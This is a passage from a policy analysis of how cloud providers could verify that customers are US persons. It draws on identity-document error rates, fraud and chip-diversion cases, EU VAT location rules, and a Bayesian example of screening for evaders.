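REAL ID is the federal standard for licenses that the government accepts at airport security. Applicants must prove citizenship or lawful status, so foreign students and workers can get REAL ID licenses too. The license does not prove citizenship, although many of the documents that applicants submit for it do (Institute for Responsive Government, 2026). The cloud provider sees only the license, even if the state has a copy of the customer's US passport on file.

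The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which certifies the state programs, has taken the same view in court. In December 2025, a DHS official in Alabama wrote that REAL ID "can be unreliable to confirm U.S. citizenship", according to Reason's *DHS Says REAL ID, Which DHS Certifies, Is Too Unreliable To Confirm* (2025). He was responding to a lawsuit by a man named Venegas, who alleges that immigration officers dismissed his Alabama REAL ID as possibly fake. The official wrote in his declaration that Venegas spent about 18 minutes in handcuffs before officers verified his citizenship, according to Biometric Update. Reason's *In Lawsuit Over Construction Raids, DHS Official Testifies ICE Agents Can't Trust* (2026) reported that the judge was skeptical of the government's position on REAL ID.

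A REAL ID is more useful for the cloud proposal than this dispute suggests, because the provider does not have to distinguish citizens from green card holders. Federal regulations require states to mark the licenses of people with temporary status as limited-term, so the Chinese student in Ohio would have a marked license. A REAL ID without the mark usually belongs to a citizen, a green card holder or someone else with long-term status, such as a refugee. An unmarked REAL ID is still weaker evidence than a passport, because it reflects the holder's status on the day of issue, and a green card holder may later have given up residence and left the country.

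No document in the table shows where a person is now, so none can confirm that the French tourist is still in New York.

### How many Americans could show one

Roughly half of Americans hold a valid passport. The rest can often prove citizenship another way, but not always quickly. The Brennan Center's *21.3 Million American Citizens of Voting Age Don’t Have Ready Access to* (2024) reports a 2023 survey finding that 9.1 percent of voting-age citizens, or 21.3 million people, lacked ready access to a passport, birth certificate, or naturalization or citizenship certificate. At least 3.8 million of them had none of these documents.

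"Ready access" meant being able to get the document by the next day, according to the Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement at the University of Maryland, which helped run the survey. The center reports that 11 percent of men and 8 percent of women lacked such access. Sherman (2026) notes in *Do nearly 1 in 10 Americans lack the ID the SAVE America* that 9 percent of adult citizens also had no unexpired driver's license.

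In the earlier example, 7,000 genuine US persons signed up for cloud accounts. If all of them were citizens and typical of the population, about 640 could not produce proof of citizenship by the next day. Cloud customers are probably more likely than average to have a passport, so the true number may be lower.

However, the survey counted birth certificates, which are of little use in a remote check. A birth certificate has no portrait, so the provider would also need a photo document and would have to rely on the names matching, and they may differ if the customer has married. The share of Americans who could prove their status with one document and a selfie is therefore well below 91 percent.

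### How often genuine customers fail

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) describes the most realistic government test, which covered the whole process. It was conducted with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for federal agencies. The 3,991 participants used their own phones to photograph their identity cards and faces for each of five commercial products. Four of the products wrongly rejected 10.5 to 15.8 percent of participants, and the fifth rejected 53.1 percent.

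At the best product's rate, a provider that checked all 7,000 genuine US persons would reject 735 of them. A real service might do somewhat better. Participants in the study did not learn whether they had passed, so they could not retake a blurred photograph. Vendors may also have improved their products since the study ended in April 2024.

One product's average rejection rate was 15.8 percent, but its rates for Black participants and for those with the darkest skin tones were both above 21.3 percent, the most the researchers would attribute to chance. The NIST guidelines now allow the face-matching error rate for any demographic group to be at most 25 percent worse than the overall rate. The product's rates for these two groups were at least a third worse than its average, although they covered the whole process and not just the face match. Another product rejected Asian American and Pacific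 Islander participants unusually rarely.

Lighting can also cause rejections. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial liveness products on 634 volunteers with three models of phone. The benchmark was to reject fewer than 3 percent of genuine users on every phone. Seven products met it when staff guided the volunteers in office lighting, four when volunteers used an automated app alone, and one in low light. The researchers estimate from their model that a product that rejects 1.4 percent of genuine users in the office would reject 2.8 percent with the app and 5.4 percent in low light.

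The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested individual steps of remote identity checks in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It evaluated 16 face-matching products with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met the minimum standards, but three failed more than half the time to match genuine users with their own documents.

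Small errors add up over several steps. Suppose a document test wrongly rejects 3.15 percent of customers, a face match 1 percent and a liveness test 6 percent. If these errors are independent, the share of genuine customers who pass all three is:

0.9685 × 0.99 × 0.94 ≈ 0.90

About 10 percent fail, close to the best result in the GSA study. The document and liveness figures come from two of the stronger products in the DHS rally, and the face match figure is the NIST limit.

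### How often fakes pass

The rally also tested seven document-checking products on licenses from Maryland and California and on fakes that a DHS laboratory supplied. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that five of the seven accepted too many fakes to meet the minimum standard. One rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10 percent of the fakes.

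The vendors Microblink and Incode identified themselves after the test. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink accepted 0.88 percent of fakes and rejected 3.15 percent of genuine documents, while Incode accepted 13.79 percent of fakes and rejected 0.6 percent of genuine documents. If 7,000 genuine customers and 10 hackers with similar fakes each went through this test once, Microblink's product would reject about 220 of the customers and probably stop every hacker. Incode's would reject about 42 customers and let one or two hackers through. A provider that dislikes losing customers has a reason to prefer Incode's result.

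Face matching is less reliable when the impostor resembles the person on the document. For the median product in the DHS test, the false match rate was 11 times higher when the two people were demographically similar, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Only seven of the 16 products had acceptable rates in these cases. The best products were still very accurate, with the vendor Shufti reporting 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or 0.02 percent.

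In the liveness test, a product from Identy.io stopped every attack but wrongly rejected 6 percent of genuine users. Such tests cover attacks presented to a camera. An impostor may instead bypass the camera and feed fabricated images or video into the checking system, in what specialists call an injection attack. AI tools have made convincing images of faces and documents easier to produce. Temoshok and colleagues warn that every kind of remote check, including live video calls with staff, is vulnerable to some extent.

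A perfect score against masks and printed photographs does not show how well a product detects AI-generated video. No comparable government figure appears to exist for injected AI-generated documents or faces. The NIST guidelines require vendors to test their software on forged media and to give the resulting miss rates, on request, to organizations that use the service. A cloud provider can ask for these rates before it buys, although each vendor may have tested against different fakes.

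Vendors can look for signs that images did not come from a real camera, and for traces that AI tools leave behind. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* investigates whether a phone's movements during a selfie can help detect fakes, but its simulated attacks were not a complete test of such defenses. Chips in identity documents protect against forgery because an AI image generator cannot produce a government's digital signature. They do not stop fabricated selfies, since an impostor could present a genuine stolen passport with a fake video of its owner.

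### Cost and completion

Vendors typically charge one or two dollars for an automated check of a document and a selfie, and more if a person reviews them. At an assumed price of $1.50, checking all 7,010 customers who declared themselves domestic would cost about $10,500. This is a minor expense for a provider whose customers rent AI chips, but one check could use up much of the first month's revenue from a server that rents for a few dollars a month.

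Lost customers may cost more. The GSA study's results leave out people who gave up partway for technical or personal reasons, so it does not give a completion rate. If 10 percent of the 7,000 genuine customers gave up and the best product in the study rejected 10.5 percent of the rest, about 5,640 would get their accounts without further help.

The provider would also need staff to deal with people who fail the document check. The NIST guidelines require a way to resolve errors and recommend trained "trusted referees", who can help applicants without the usual documents.

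### The IDScan breach

On September 1, 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a dark-web marketplace with ties to Russia was selling access to scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driver's licenses. The scans were linked to IDScan, a company that checks identity documents for other businesses. In a notice dated September 4, IDScan confirmed that an intruder may have copied customer information from its cloud, including names and license numbers (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*).

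The size of the breach is uncertain. *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale* (McConvey, 2026) gives a figure of 170 million documents, while *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that a later official filing lists 13 million affected people. A person may have had the same license scanned many times, and a marketplace has reason to exaggerate what it is selling, but neither necessarily explains the whole gap. *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (Techdirt, 2026) reports that the intruders had access to new scans for more than a year.

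A breach that exposes scans of driver's licenses puts people at risk of identity theft and makes later document checks less reliable. A criminal with a scan of a real license has a name, date of birth and license number that match the state's records. Checking those details then offers little protection, so the provider depends more on detecting a copied document or a fake face. A rule that led cloud providers to collect millions of American licenses could therefore help criminals impersonate Americans.

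Providers can reduce this risk by not keeping the images. In the GSA study, vendors had to delete participants' data within 24 hours. The NIST guidelines require a lasting record of the document's type, its issuer and how the checker validated it, but a company can keep that record without storing an image of the document. McConvey expected the breach to renew debate about whether encrypted vaults or digital tokens should replace stored images. Deletion would have limited what intruders could take from earlier years, though it would not have stopped intruders who could copy each scan as it arrived.

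### Asking Americans for passports

Identity documents can correct some of the mistakes that other signals cause. A US citizen in Berlin may have a German payment card and IP address, but her US passport shows that she is a US person. A green card does the same for an immigrant in Chicago who still pays with a card from her home country.

To catch impostors, though, the provider would have to ask customers who look domestic for identity documents. In the example, that means asking all 7,010 customers who declared themselves US persons, including the 7,000 whom a foreign-only duty was meant to exempt.

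If the provider accepts any driver's license, most domestic customers can comply, but the provider will learn only their identity, not whether they are citizens or permanent residents. If it insists on passports, green cards or other photo documents that prove status, many Americans will not have one. Until customers can widely use credentials that confirm only US-person status, those who have a suitable document must also hand over details the provider does not need, such as a date of birth.

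A company's status does not depend on its employees' passports. An engineer with a US passport can open an account for a foreign company, and one with an Indian passport can open an account for an American company. Even when the customer is an individual, a genuine passport establishes only the status of its holder, who may have lent or sold the use of it to the person who will control the server.

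## Nominees and shell companies

A nominee is a person or company that opens an account in its own name for someone else. The man in Lagos who borrowed his sister's card could instead ask her to open the account. Her name, card and Houston address are genuine, and she signs up over her home connection. If the provider asks for more, she can show a US passport and take a selfie that matches it. All of this evidence is accurate, but it identifies her rather than her brother, who will control the server.

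Comparing signals does not help detect a nominee, because a nominee's details all belong to one real person and agree with each other. A thief with a stolen card, by contrast, may have the wrong IP address or fail a face match, so a provider might find a contradiction by comparing several signals.

The 2024 proposal's provisions on resale and beneficial owners might require the provider to verify the brother, but the provider would first have to learn that he exists.

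### Americans who helped North Korean workers

The best-documented cases of Americans fronting for foreigners come from the job market. North Korea has thousands of skilled IT workers around the world who apply for remote jobs under false, stolen or borrowed American identities. Christina Chapman helped some of them from her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the workers used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 US companies and two international ones. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025, and in July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

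The employers mailed laptops to Chapman's house, believing their new staff lived there. She kept many of them running and labeled each with the company and identity it belonged to. Fortune (2025) reported from court documents that she also installed remote-access software and filled out identity forms. A worker abroad could then control a laptop in Arizona. An FBI agent explained in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Christina Chapman* that employers who checked their logs saw a US IP address and took it as confirmation.

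Fox News reported that investigators noticed dozens of remote hires had given the same Arizona address, and that someone was reaching company systems from unexpected countries. The shared address was probably harder for any one employer to notice, because the 68 identities were spread over 311 companies. Many employers may have had only one such worker, and one employee in Arizona is not suspicious. The FBI searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops.

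Most of the Americans in this case were victims of identity theft, and a good face match might have exposed the impostors. It would not expose a willing nominee, who can take the selfie in person. US courts have also convicted several citizens, including an active-duty soldier, who lent workers their own identities or hosted laptops for them, according to The Record.

### From employers to cloud providers

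These schemes defeated hiring checks, but the same methods would work on a cloud provider, which relies on the same kinds of evidence. A provider would probably find a nominee harder to notice than the employers did. An employer interviews the worker, sends equipment to a real address and pays wages that someone has to report to the tax authorities, while a cloud provider may receive only a web form and a card payment. No published figures appear to exist on how many cloud customers use nominees.

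Amazon caught one remote worker through a typing delay. A staffing agency had hired the worker, who was supposedly in Arizona, as an administrator. Security software on the company laptop showed that keystrokes took about 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of a few dozen, according to heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*. Someone far away was controlling the laptop. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said the company would not have found the worker if it hadn't been looking for North Koreans, according to Frank on Fraud's *A Tiny Lag in Her Keystrokes Gave Her Away* (2025).

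Amazon could measure this because it owned the laptop. A cloud provider normally has no software on its customers' computers. The response-time tests that reveal some proxies would not help, because the browser on a hosted laptop runs in Arizona and responds as quickly as a browser on any other computer there.

Police can easily reach a nominee in the United States, unlike a hacker abroad. A provider could ask every customer whether the account is for someone else, and a false answer would carry more risk for the nominee than for the person abroad. If investigators later trace an attack to the account, they can also question the nominee. That serves one of the proposal's aims, but only after the attack, and the nominee may not know who was really giving the orders.

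### Companies that exist only on paper

A shell company is a legal entity with little or no business of its own. Two US nationals, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, set up several for another group of North Korean workers. In April 2026, a federal judge sentenced them to 108 and 92 months in prison. The scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans, placed workers at more than 100 US companies and earned more than $5 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

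The shell companies, including Hopana Tech LLC and Independent Lab LLC, made the workers look like staff of legitimate American businesses. The companies had no employees or operations, but they had bank accounts and, as the US Department of Justice said when Zhenxing Wang pleaded guilty, their own websites.

A shell company organized in a US state is a US person under the cloud proposal, whoever runs it. It could give a provider both a certificate of formation and a US payment method if asked. The proposal therefore relies on identifying the company's beneficial owners.

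This works if a foreigner appears in the ownership records. It might not have exposed the Wangs' companies, because the men who created them were Americans. If someone overseas really directed a company, there might be no document naming them.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

A foreigner living abroad can form a company in a US state, and most states do not record who owns it. Congress tried to fill this gap in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which initially required many businesses to tell the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, who their owners, officers and other controlling persons were. Supporters said the information would help the authorities uncover abuse of shell companies, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*.

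In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted companies formed in the United States from beneficial ownership reporting, and a final rule that took effect on August 14, 2026 made the exemption permanent. FinCEN will also delete information it already holds about people it reasonably believes to be US persons, according to the US Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security.

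Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction still have to report their beneficial owners, and they need not report owners who are US persons. The registry still covers companies that are openly foreign, but a foreigner can form a Delaware company without reporting to it. The Corporate Transparency Act remains law, and the law firm Butler Snow thinks the final rule may not settle the matter for domestic companies.

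Even before the exemption, a cloud provider could not have searched the registry, because Congress restricted access mainly to government agencies and to financial institutions that had their customers' consent. A later cloud rule might have given providers access, but that access would now be of little use for checking domestic companies.

A provider that wants to know who owns a company can instead consult:

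- state business registers, which usually show when a company was formed and who accepts legal papers for it, but rarely its owners
- the filings of listed companies, which name large shareholders and often subsidiaries
- foreign company registers, some of which publish the names of controlling individuals
- commercial ownership databases, which combine public records and have many of the same gaps
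- the customer's own shareholder list or operating agreement

When the customer is a small private company in the United States, its own documents may be the only source that names its owners. The provider is then relying on a more detailed form of self-declaration.

### Chips for China through US and Asian companies

Export cases show how companies have obtained advanced American chips for Chinese customers. Most involve chips rather than cloud accounts, but the sellers faced much the same problem as a cloud provider. The buyer was a company in an acceptable country, but someone else was going to use the product.

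Hao Global LLC, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on October 10, 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the US Department of Justice. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called Hao Global a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". He said companies and individuals with ties to China, including a Hong Kong logistics company, had funded the scheme with more than $50 million in wire transfers, KEDT (2025) reported. Two other men charged in connection with the scheme, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

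Most of the allegations in a larger case are still unproved. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao for conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he did so partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. Attorney General Todd Blanche alleged that Shao used his own companies as a front to hide who the orders were for.

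The servers were worth about $2.5 billion, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators kept non-working replicas to show inspectors after the real servers had gone to China. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that one participant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. His plea does not establish the allegations against Shao or Megaspeed.

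A Chinese company could also rent computing power. The Shanghai startup INF Tech could not have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips for use in China, but it gained access to 2,300 of them through a Jakarta company that operated the chips. Lawyers considered this legal at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

The November 2026 rule would probably require a license for a similar arrangement today. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. About 760 H100 chips reach that level, and fewer Blackwell chips would, because they are faster. But the license requirement still depends on what the exporter or operator knows about its customer, so a front company that hid its Chinese parent could evade the rule just as it could evade the cloud proposal.

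### Chinese-owned companies in California

Some companies with Chinese owners buy advanced chips openly in the United States. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Nvidia customers as Chinese-owned. One is RiCloud AI, a San Jose data center company whose parent is Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings of Shenzhen. Nvidia classes its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its public filings, according to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026). US authorities had not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of a violation, according to *CBS* (2026), a summary of the findings by the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

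The other company is Aivres, the former US arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur. In March 2023, the Commerce Department put Inspur on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that exporters generally cannot supply with controlled goods without a license. The California business then changed its name to Aivres but kept the same offices and staff, according to a New York Times investigation that Eastern Mirror summarized. Aivres itself was not on the list. The Times found that Aivres had exported more than $3 billion worth of servers with Blackwell chips, and that the servers went first to Southeast Asia.

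It is unclear who owns Aivres now. CBS described it as Chinese-owned, but an analyst quoted by Asia Times said it was no longer a subsidiary of Inspur's listed company. Both could be true if the shares moved to another Chinese owner. A cloud provider that spends a few minutes reviewing a sign-up form is unlikely to settle a question that is still unclear after several press investigations.

### The suspended affiliates rule

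The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to stop listed companies from using unlisted affiliates. Its affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions of the Entity List and certain related lists to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed entities. Under the rule, exporters could no longer have relied on checking a foreign buyer's name against the lists.

The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for one year on November 10, 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until January 10, 2027. If the rule returns, chip exporters will have to apply its ownership calculation alongside the headquarters test.

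The two tests can give different answers. A Malaysian company 60 percent owned by a listed Chinese shareholder would fall under the affiliates rule. If the shareholder sold down to 40 percent and no other listed entity held a stake, the company would fall outside the rule, although the shareholder might still be able to direct the business. Neither calculation would detect a nominee who secretly held the stake for someone else.

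### What a provider can notice at sign-up

Fronts sometimes look odd even when their documents are genuine. In November 2025, the US Department of Justice alleged that Janford Realtor, LLC, of Tampa, Florida, was a front for buying Nvidia chips and exporting them illegally to China. A seller might have wondered why a company with that name needed AI chips. One of the accused had tried to rename it "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

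A cloud provider could look for similar signs, but each has common innocent explanations.

| What the provider may notice | Why it can point to a front | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The company is only a few weeks old | Someone may have formed it just to open the account | Every start-up is new |
| Several customers share an address | One person may be running several identities, as at Chapman's house | Many companies use the same mail service or registered agent |
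| Spending is far above the company's apparent means | Someone else may be paying, as with Hao Global | Investors fund many start-ups before they have revenue |
| The company's business does not fit the order | The business may be a cover, as prosecutors allege of Janford | Companies change their business and keep an old name |
| An unrelated foreign company pays | The payer may be the real customer | A foreign investor or client may be covering the cost |

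These signs are most useful for large orders, where the provider's sales staff can ask where the money comes from and what the chips are for. On orders of that size, the provider can also afford to have someone read the answers and look up the company.

They are much less useful against the hackers the department first designed the proposal to counter. Anyone can afford a server that costs a few dollars a month, and almost any kind of business might use one. If a nominee opens one account with each of ten providers, the providers may also miss the shared address, because each sees only its own account.

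The private agreement between a nominee and the real user does not appear on any form, so the provider cannot see who gives the nominee instructions, who repays the bill or who else has the password. If a nominee in Houston rents one small server, pays for it from her own bank account and lets her brother, the real user, use a computer in her house, her account looks like any other domestic customer's.

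## Combining signals into a decision

By the end of sign-up, a provider may have a customer's declaration of status, card country code, billing address and IP location. None of these alone establishes whether the customer is foreign, so the provider must use them together to choose one of three actions. It can treat the customer as domestic and ask nothing more, treat the customer as foreign and verify their identity, or ask for stronger proof. The last option, called a step-up check, is only for customers whose first signals raise doubt.

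A simple rule for choosing among them might be:

- **Treat as foreign** anyone who declares foreign status.
- **Treat as domestic** anyone who claims to be a US person and whose other signals all point to the United States.
- **Request a step-up check** from anyone who claims to be a US person but has at least one signal that points abroad.

Under this rule, the US citizen in Berlin gets a step-up check, which she can pass with her passport.

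A false positive is a domestic customer whom the provider flags as possibly foreign, and a false negative is a foreign customer it treats as domestic. A step-up check can correct a false positive, though it inconveniences the customer. Nothing corrects a false negative at sign-up, because the provider has no reason to look at the account again.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 cloud proposal does not say how many signals are enough, so providers would have to design the sorting rule themselves. It would require procedures that give the provider a "sound basis" for verifying who its customers are, and "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person. It also includes a kind of step-up check for companies. If the usual methods fail or leave the provider in doubt, the provider would have to seek more information about the people behind the account, including those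 who sign for it. That check is meant to establish who those people are, not whether they are American.

### Two matching items under EU tax law

European tax law has a more exact rule for a similar problem. Since January 1, 2015, companies that sell electronic services to private customers in the EU have generally had to charge the value-added tax (VAT) of the country where the customer lives. Electronic services include streaming, software downloads and web hosting. The seller must therefore determine which country each customer lives in, usually without meeting them.

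The regulation, in the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, lists the evidence a seller can use:

- the customer's billing address
- the IP address of the customer's device, or another method of geolocation
- bank details, such as the location of the account or the billing address that the bank holds
- the country code on the customer's SIM card
- the location of the landline that delivers the service
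- other commercially relevant information

For some services, the seller needs only one fact. If the customer receives the service over a mobile network, for example, the seller presumes that the customer lives in the SIM card's country. In most other cases, the seller needs two items from the list that do not contradict each other. A billing address in Lyon and a French IP address place the customer in France. If the IP address is Belgian, the seller needs another item, such as a French bank account.

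A seller that wants to depart from the SIM card or landline presumption needs three pieces of evidence that agree. A tax authority can overturn the seller's conclusion only if there are signs of misuse or abuse by the seller. A seller that followed the rule honestly is therefore fairly safe, even if the customer turns out to live elsewhere. The cloud proposal offers providers no comparable protection because it does not specify how much evidence is enough.

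The European Commission, in a memorandum that EU Monitor reproduces, called the two-item requirement "particularly onerous" for small businesses. Since 2019, a seller based in the EU has needed only one item if its sales of this kind do not exceed €100,000 in the current or the previous year. That item must come from someone other than the seller or the customer, such as a bank or payment company. A small seller therefore cannot rely on an address that the customer typed in, although a large seller can count it as one of its two items.

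### What sellers do when the items disagree

Deloitte interviewed 39 businesses, eight associations and a tax advisory firm for the European Commission's *VAT Aspects of cross-border e-commerce* (2016). The sample was not statistically representative, and most of the businesses were large. Those that collected two items of location evidence said the items matched for 90 to 99 percent of sales. At those rates, a provider with a million accounts would have between 10,000 and 100,000 customers with conflicting details.

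When evidence of a customer's location conflicted, some sellers collected a further item of evidence, often the customer's own statement. Others ranked the evidence, for example by using the IP address whenever it conflicted with the billing address, although the regulation gives no ranking. Some relied on customers' registration details and compared them with the IP address only in occasional random checks. They often ignored a single mismatch, assuming the customer was on holiday.

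More than half of the businesses had trouble locating customers. Many collected only one item even though the rule required more, because they had concluded that a second was expensive and often did not change the answer. Extra questions also drove customers away. At one business, completed purchases fell significantly after it added a single question to its registration form. Another avoided the problem by refusing customers from other EU countries.

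A high match rate shows that two items agree, but not that they are right. Tax authorities have seldom checked whether they are. The Czech and German national audit offices' *Report on the coordinated audit* (NKÚ and BRH, 2019), which covered January 2015 to June 2017, found that tax authorities in both countries had only in isolated cases requested sellers' records or checked whether tax returns were accurate.

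The tax rule can work despite this because few buyers gain much by lying. Standard VAT rates in the EU range from 17 to 27 percent, so a false address saves at most about €1 on a service that costs €10 before tax. If the seller charges the same final price everywhere, the buyer saves nothing. The European Commission report found that customers who disguised their IP addresses seemed to want another country's entertainment catalogue, not a lower tax rate. A third of the businesses with location problems said customers gave wrong information, but it was unclear how much of this was deliberate.

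The EU's experience is a reasonable guide to how often honest customers' details conflict. But it provides little evidence of how well requiring two matching items would work against a foreign hacker, who has much more to gain by appearing domestic and may arrange for the items to match.

### An illustration with one million accounts

The numbers in this example are invented because there are no published figures on how many cloud customers disguise where they are from. A provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 600,000 are domestic, 396,000 belong to honest foreign customers and 4,000 belong to foreign customers who try to look American ("evaders"). The provider flags any account with at least one foreign signal, including a declaration of foreign status.

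| Group | Accounts | Share with a foreign signal | Flagged | Never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 600,000 | 12% | 72,000 | 528,000 |
| Honest foreign | 396,000 | 98% | 388,080 | 7,920 |
| Evasive foreign | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 3,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 460,280 | 539,720 |

The system flags 388,280 of the 400,000 foreign customers, or 97 percent, but misses 3,800 of the 4,000 evaders, or 95 percent. The overall rate stays high despite these misses because honest foreign customers outnumber evaders by 99 to 1. A regulator that asked only for the share of foreign customers identified would therefore not learn that most evaders go undetected.

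Most of the flagged accounts are easy to deal with, because honest foreigners will usually say they are foreign. If all of them do, the provider is left with 72,200 flagged customers who claim to be domestic. Of these, 72,000 are telling the truth and 200 are not, so the provider has to send step-up checks to 360 domestic customers for every evader.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

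odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the customer belongs to one group, divided by its probability if the customer belongs to the other. A ratio above 1 favors the first group, a ratio below 1 favors the second, and a ratio near 1 means the evidence barely helps tell the groups apart.

The example has 396,000 honest foreign accounts and 600,000 domestic ones, so the odds that an account is honest foreign rather than domestic start at 0.66 to 1. A foreign signal appears for 98 percent of the honest foreign customers and 12 percent of the domestic ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.12, or about 8.2. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 5.4 to 1. If no foreign signal appears, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.88, and the odds fall to 0.015 to 1. The signals therefore separate these two groups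 very well.

The same calculation for evaders gives a very different result.

| Comparison | Odds before | Odds after a foreign signal | Odds after no foreign signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest foreign to domestic | 0.66 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 0.015 to 1 |
| Evasive foreign to domestic | 1 to 150 | 1 to 360 | 1 to 139 |

A foreign signal makes it less likely that an account belongs to an evader, because its likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.12, or about 0.42. Domestic customers show foreign signals for innocent reasons, while evaders try to avoid them. A clean record slightly raises the odds of evasion. A provider that only wanted to find evaders would do better to question unflagged customers, but it would have to check more than half a million people, nearly all of them domestic.

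### Adding another signal

Suppose the provider also checks the country of each customer's phone number. Among the accounts it has not yet flagged, the number is foreign for 4 percent of domestic customers and 80 percent of honest foreigners.

An evader who has already arranged an American card, address and internet connection will probably arrange an American telephone number too. Suppose only 2 percent forget. The new signal would then expose 2 percent of evaders, compared with 80 percent of honest foreigners.

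| Group | Not flagged so far | Newly flagged | Still never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 528,000 | 21,120 | 506,880 |
| Honest foreign | 7,920 | 6,336 | 1,584 |
| Evaders, if the new signal were independent | 3,800 | 3,040 | 760 |
| Evaders, if they choose their signals together | 3,800 | 76 | 3,724 |

The new signal removes most of the remaining errors among honest foreign customers. It catches only 76 more evaders and flags 21,120 more domestic customers, or about 278 for each additional evader.

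The difference between the last two rows comes from an assumption about independence. Two signals are independent within a group if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. In that case, the provider can multiply their likelihood ratios:

odds after both = odds before × ratio for signal 1 × ratio for signal 2

If the signals are not independent, the second likelihood ratio has to take the first signal into account. It should use the share of people with an American telephone number among evaders who already look American in every other way. In the example that share is 98 percent, against 96 percent for domestic customers, so the likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.96, or about 1.02. The new signal barely changes the odds, which move from 1 in 139 to 1 in 136. A provider that wrongly assumed independence would put the odds at 1 in 667 and think it had removed most of the evaders.

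Signals can also be dependent among domestic customers. Suppose 5 percent of them have a foreign card and 5 percent have a foreign IP address. If these were independent, only 0.25 percent would have both. But Americans who live abroad tend to have both, and if those who do make up 2 percent of domestic customers, the pair is at least eight times as common as independence would imply. A provider that multiplied the ratios would be far too confident that a customer with both was foreign.

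A signal is more useful against evaders if it is hard to control or if they have to keep controlling it. An evader chooses a payment card once but has to hide his location at every login. If 5 percent of evaders revealed their location each month, independently of earlier months, about 46 percent would have done so at least once within a year. But a careful evader may never reveal his location, and over the year the provider would also flag more domestic customers who traveled abroad.

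The EU tax rule considers only the circumstances at the time of the taxable sale, so it does not use later evidence. The cloud proposal would require providers to check periodically that customers' information is accurate, which would give them a reason to look at later logins.

### What changes when one input changes

The next table returns to the original example, without the telephone signal, and changes one rate at a time.

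| Change | Total flagged | Domestic customers flagged | Evaders who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460,280 | 72,000 | 3,800 |
| Foreign signals appear for 6% of domestic customers, not 12% | 424,280 | 36,000 | 3,800 |
| Foreign signals appear for 90% of honest foreigners, not 98% | 428,600 | 72,000 | 3,800 |
| Foreign signals appear for 50% of evaders, not 5% | 462,080 | 72,000 | 2,000 |

Halving the false positive rate spares 36,000 domestic customers a check but doesn't change how many evaders are caught. Only the last change affects that number. It barely alters the total number of flagged accounts, so a provider that tracked only that total would hardly notice whether it was catching 200 evaders or 2,000.

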